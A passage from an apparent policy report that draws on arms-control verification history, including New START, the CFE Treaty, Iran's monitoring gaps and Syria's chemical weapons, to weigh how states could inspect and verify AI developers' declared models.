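New START failed even though its procedures worked. In March 2020 both countries suspended inspections because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying sanctions and travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would continue to observe the numerical limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, but the United States could do little except withhold its data in return. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

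The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe lasted longer and ended more gradually. Twenty-two countries signed it in November 1990 and accepted limits on tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. They exchanged detailed lists of these weapons and inspected each other's forces, and by the end of 1995 they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

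The signatories also disagreed about which weapons the treaty covered. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the treaty's area. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment was exempt. The other signatories objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the divisions' equipment. A developer could make similar moves by transferring models to a foreign subsidiary or relabelling a product team as a research group.

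Russia stopped taking part in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007, after years of argument over NATO's enlargement and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. NATO countries kept sending Russia data on their forces until 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

In both cases the inspectors worked for the parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that this is true of 95% of the inspection arrangements for two-country treaties in their database. This arrangement is efficient, but a dispute about something else, such as a war, can end the inspections. A separate inspectorate can at least keep its staff, records and equipment while its members disagree. The OPCW, for example, continued to work on Syria's declaration for more than a decade despite obstruction by the Syrian government.

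A legal reporting requirement binds companies only until the government withdraws it, as President Trump did with the federal reporting rule in January 2025. Voluntary access is even less secure because the company itself can withdraw it, as METR found when Anthropic dropped a planned check.

States seem at least as likely to withdraw from an AI declaration agreement as they were from nuclear agreements. The United States and Russia accepted limits on nuclear weapons partly because neither expected a small advantage to be decisive. But a country that came to expect a permanent lead in AI would have a strong reason to leave just when the other side most needed its declarations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which would be long enough to train a new model.

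### The gap in Iran's record

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran allowed the IAEA to monitor much more than its uranium, including the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring. It let the agency's cameras keep filming for a time but never handed over the recordings. In June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed.

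The agency then said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and could not restore it. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at declared sites, but they could not tell how many others Iran had made without monitoring or where it had put them.

Inspectors continued to measure the enriched uranium until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Iran suspended cooperation in July and later allowed some inspections, but not at the bombed sites. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium there too, and that a check was long overdue. Flatoff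 dates the start of a new American and Israeli war against Iran to 28 February 2026, which must have made a recount harder.

AI inspectors would face this problem after any interruption, even an ordinary one. An evaluator's contract might run out, a company might change its logging software, or a legislature might stop funding the regulator. A company could leave a six-week gap in its records without trying to deceive anyone.

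A gap in inspections is more damaging for models than for uranium because copying a model leaves the original in place. If inspectors return and find all 440.9 kg of uranium, they know that nobody has taken any, but finding every declared model would not rule out copies made during the gap.

Some gaps in the record would be easier to prevent with software than with cameras. Cameras in Iran filmed for more than a year, but the recordings were of no use to inspectors because Iran held them. A developer's systems could instead keep sending encrypted logs to an outside keeper during a legal dispute, so that inspectors could fill in the record afterward. Under an agreement between states, though, the host government could cut the connection.

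### When a government protects its company

A developer's own government could cause several of these failures. It may depend on the company's models for intelligence work and cyber defence, or regard the company's lead as part of the country's strength. It could warn the company before a foreign inspection, classify an internal model as a military secret, or tell its regulator not to ask the company about its internal models.

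Russia gave Syria this kind of protection, which can spare a state the consequences of a violation even after it is detected. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation that had blamed Syria for the sarin attack. It was still defending its position in September 2026, after the discovery of the hidden weapons, when its ambassador told the Security Council that the file could have closed much earlier if the OPCW's staff had acted in good faith, according to the United Nations transcript.

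Governments also have reasons to be less protective. A government itself needs an accurate inventory of what its companies are building, partly to avoid being surprised or overpowered by them. Rival companies in the same country will object if one gets special treatment. And a government that hides a model from a foreign partner has to keep the secret within a commercial workforce that includes many foreign employees and that competitors' recruiters and journalists can approach.

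These considerations suggest that a government would be more likely to hide a model from another state than to not know about it. The exception would be a government that depended so heavily on one developer that officials avoided asking questions whose answers might force them to act. Soviet officials disguised a weapons programme as a civilian industry. A modern government could similarly disguise a military model in a company's data centre as a civilian one and instruct the company to falsify its inventory.

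### Regimes that worked, as far as anyone knows

Inspection has a better record than these failures suggest. Baker reviewed nuclear arms control up to 2023 and found no known major failure in what he counts as the five strongest verification systems: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the INF Treaty, START, New START, and the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. A few countries attempted serious violations under these systems, which detected them all. The older IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but in each case the country's weapons programme was abandoned, or discovered by others, before it produced a bomb.

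In some of the failures above, verifiers found evidence of a problem but found it much harder to get a government to act on it. Inspectors worked out from growth media that Iraq had made biological agents, before anyone defected. The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration within months and never certified it as complete. The United States detected the 9M729 missile without an inspection.

However, Baker defines success generously, counting even late detection. The United States did not conclude that Russia had violated the INF Treaty until 2014, several years after early tests of the missile in question. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning".

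Five systems are also too few to support a confident estimate. If each had an independent 45% chance of a major failure, the chance of seeing no major failures would still be about 5% (0.55⁵). This calculation counts IAEA safeguards as a single trial, although they cover well over a hundred countries, so the evidence is somewhat better than it suggests. But most of those countries never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of how well inspectors would catch one that did.

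The record also omits undiscovered violations. Until November 2011, Libya would have counted as a success. It had volunteered its declaration, admitted inspectors and begun to destroy its stock, and the inspectors had not publicly disputed its figures. If Gaddafi had stayed in power, its undeclared shells might still be hidden and Libya might still be an example of honest disarmament. Much of what outsiders know about Syria, Libya and the Soviet programme comes from defectors or from governments that replaced the ones that lied. Where a government has stayed in power and its scientists have stayed silent, outsiders cannot tell an honest declaration from one that omits a hidden stock.
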